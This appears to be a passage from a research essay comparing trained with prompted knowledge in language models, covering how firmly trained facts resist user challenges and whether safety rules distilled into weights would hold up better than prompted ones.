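Giving up a false claim when challenged isn't necessarily a weakness. Telling a prompted model to reason from first principles in effect tells it to ignore its prompt, and the true fact is still in its weights. Firmness is useful when the document is right and users raise mistaken objections, but if the document is wrong, a trained error will be harder to correct than a bad passage in a prompt. These claims also contradicted what the model had learned, or at least what was true, while most company documents only add to what it has learned. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how firmly a model holds ordinary new facts.

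For documents that state how a model should behave, such as a set of safety rules, the main reason to train is to avoid keeping them in the context window whenever the model is used. Charakorn and colleagues call such prompts prime candidates for distillation for this reason. The closest evidence on whether trained rules would also hold up better than prompted ones is Slocum and colleagues' comparison of prompting with training, but it covers only factual claims, and they name values and norms as a gap in their work. A model could keep insisting on a wrong oven temperature it was trained on and still abandon a trained rule of conduct when a user argues against it.
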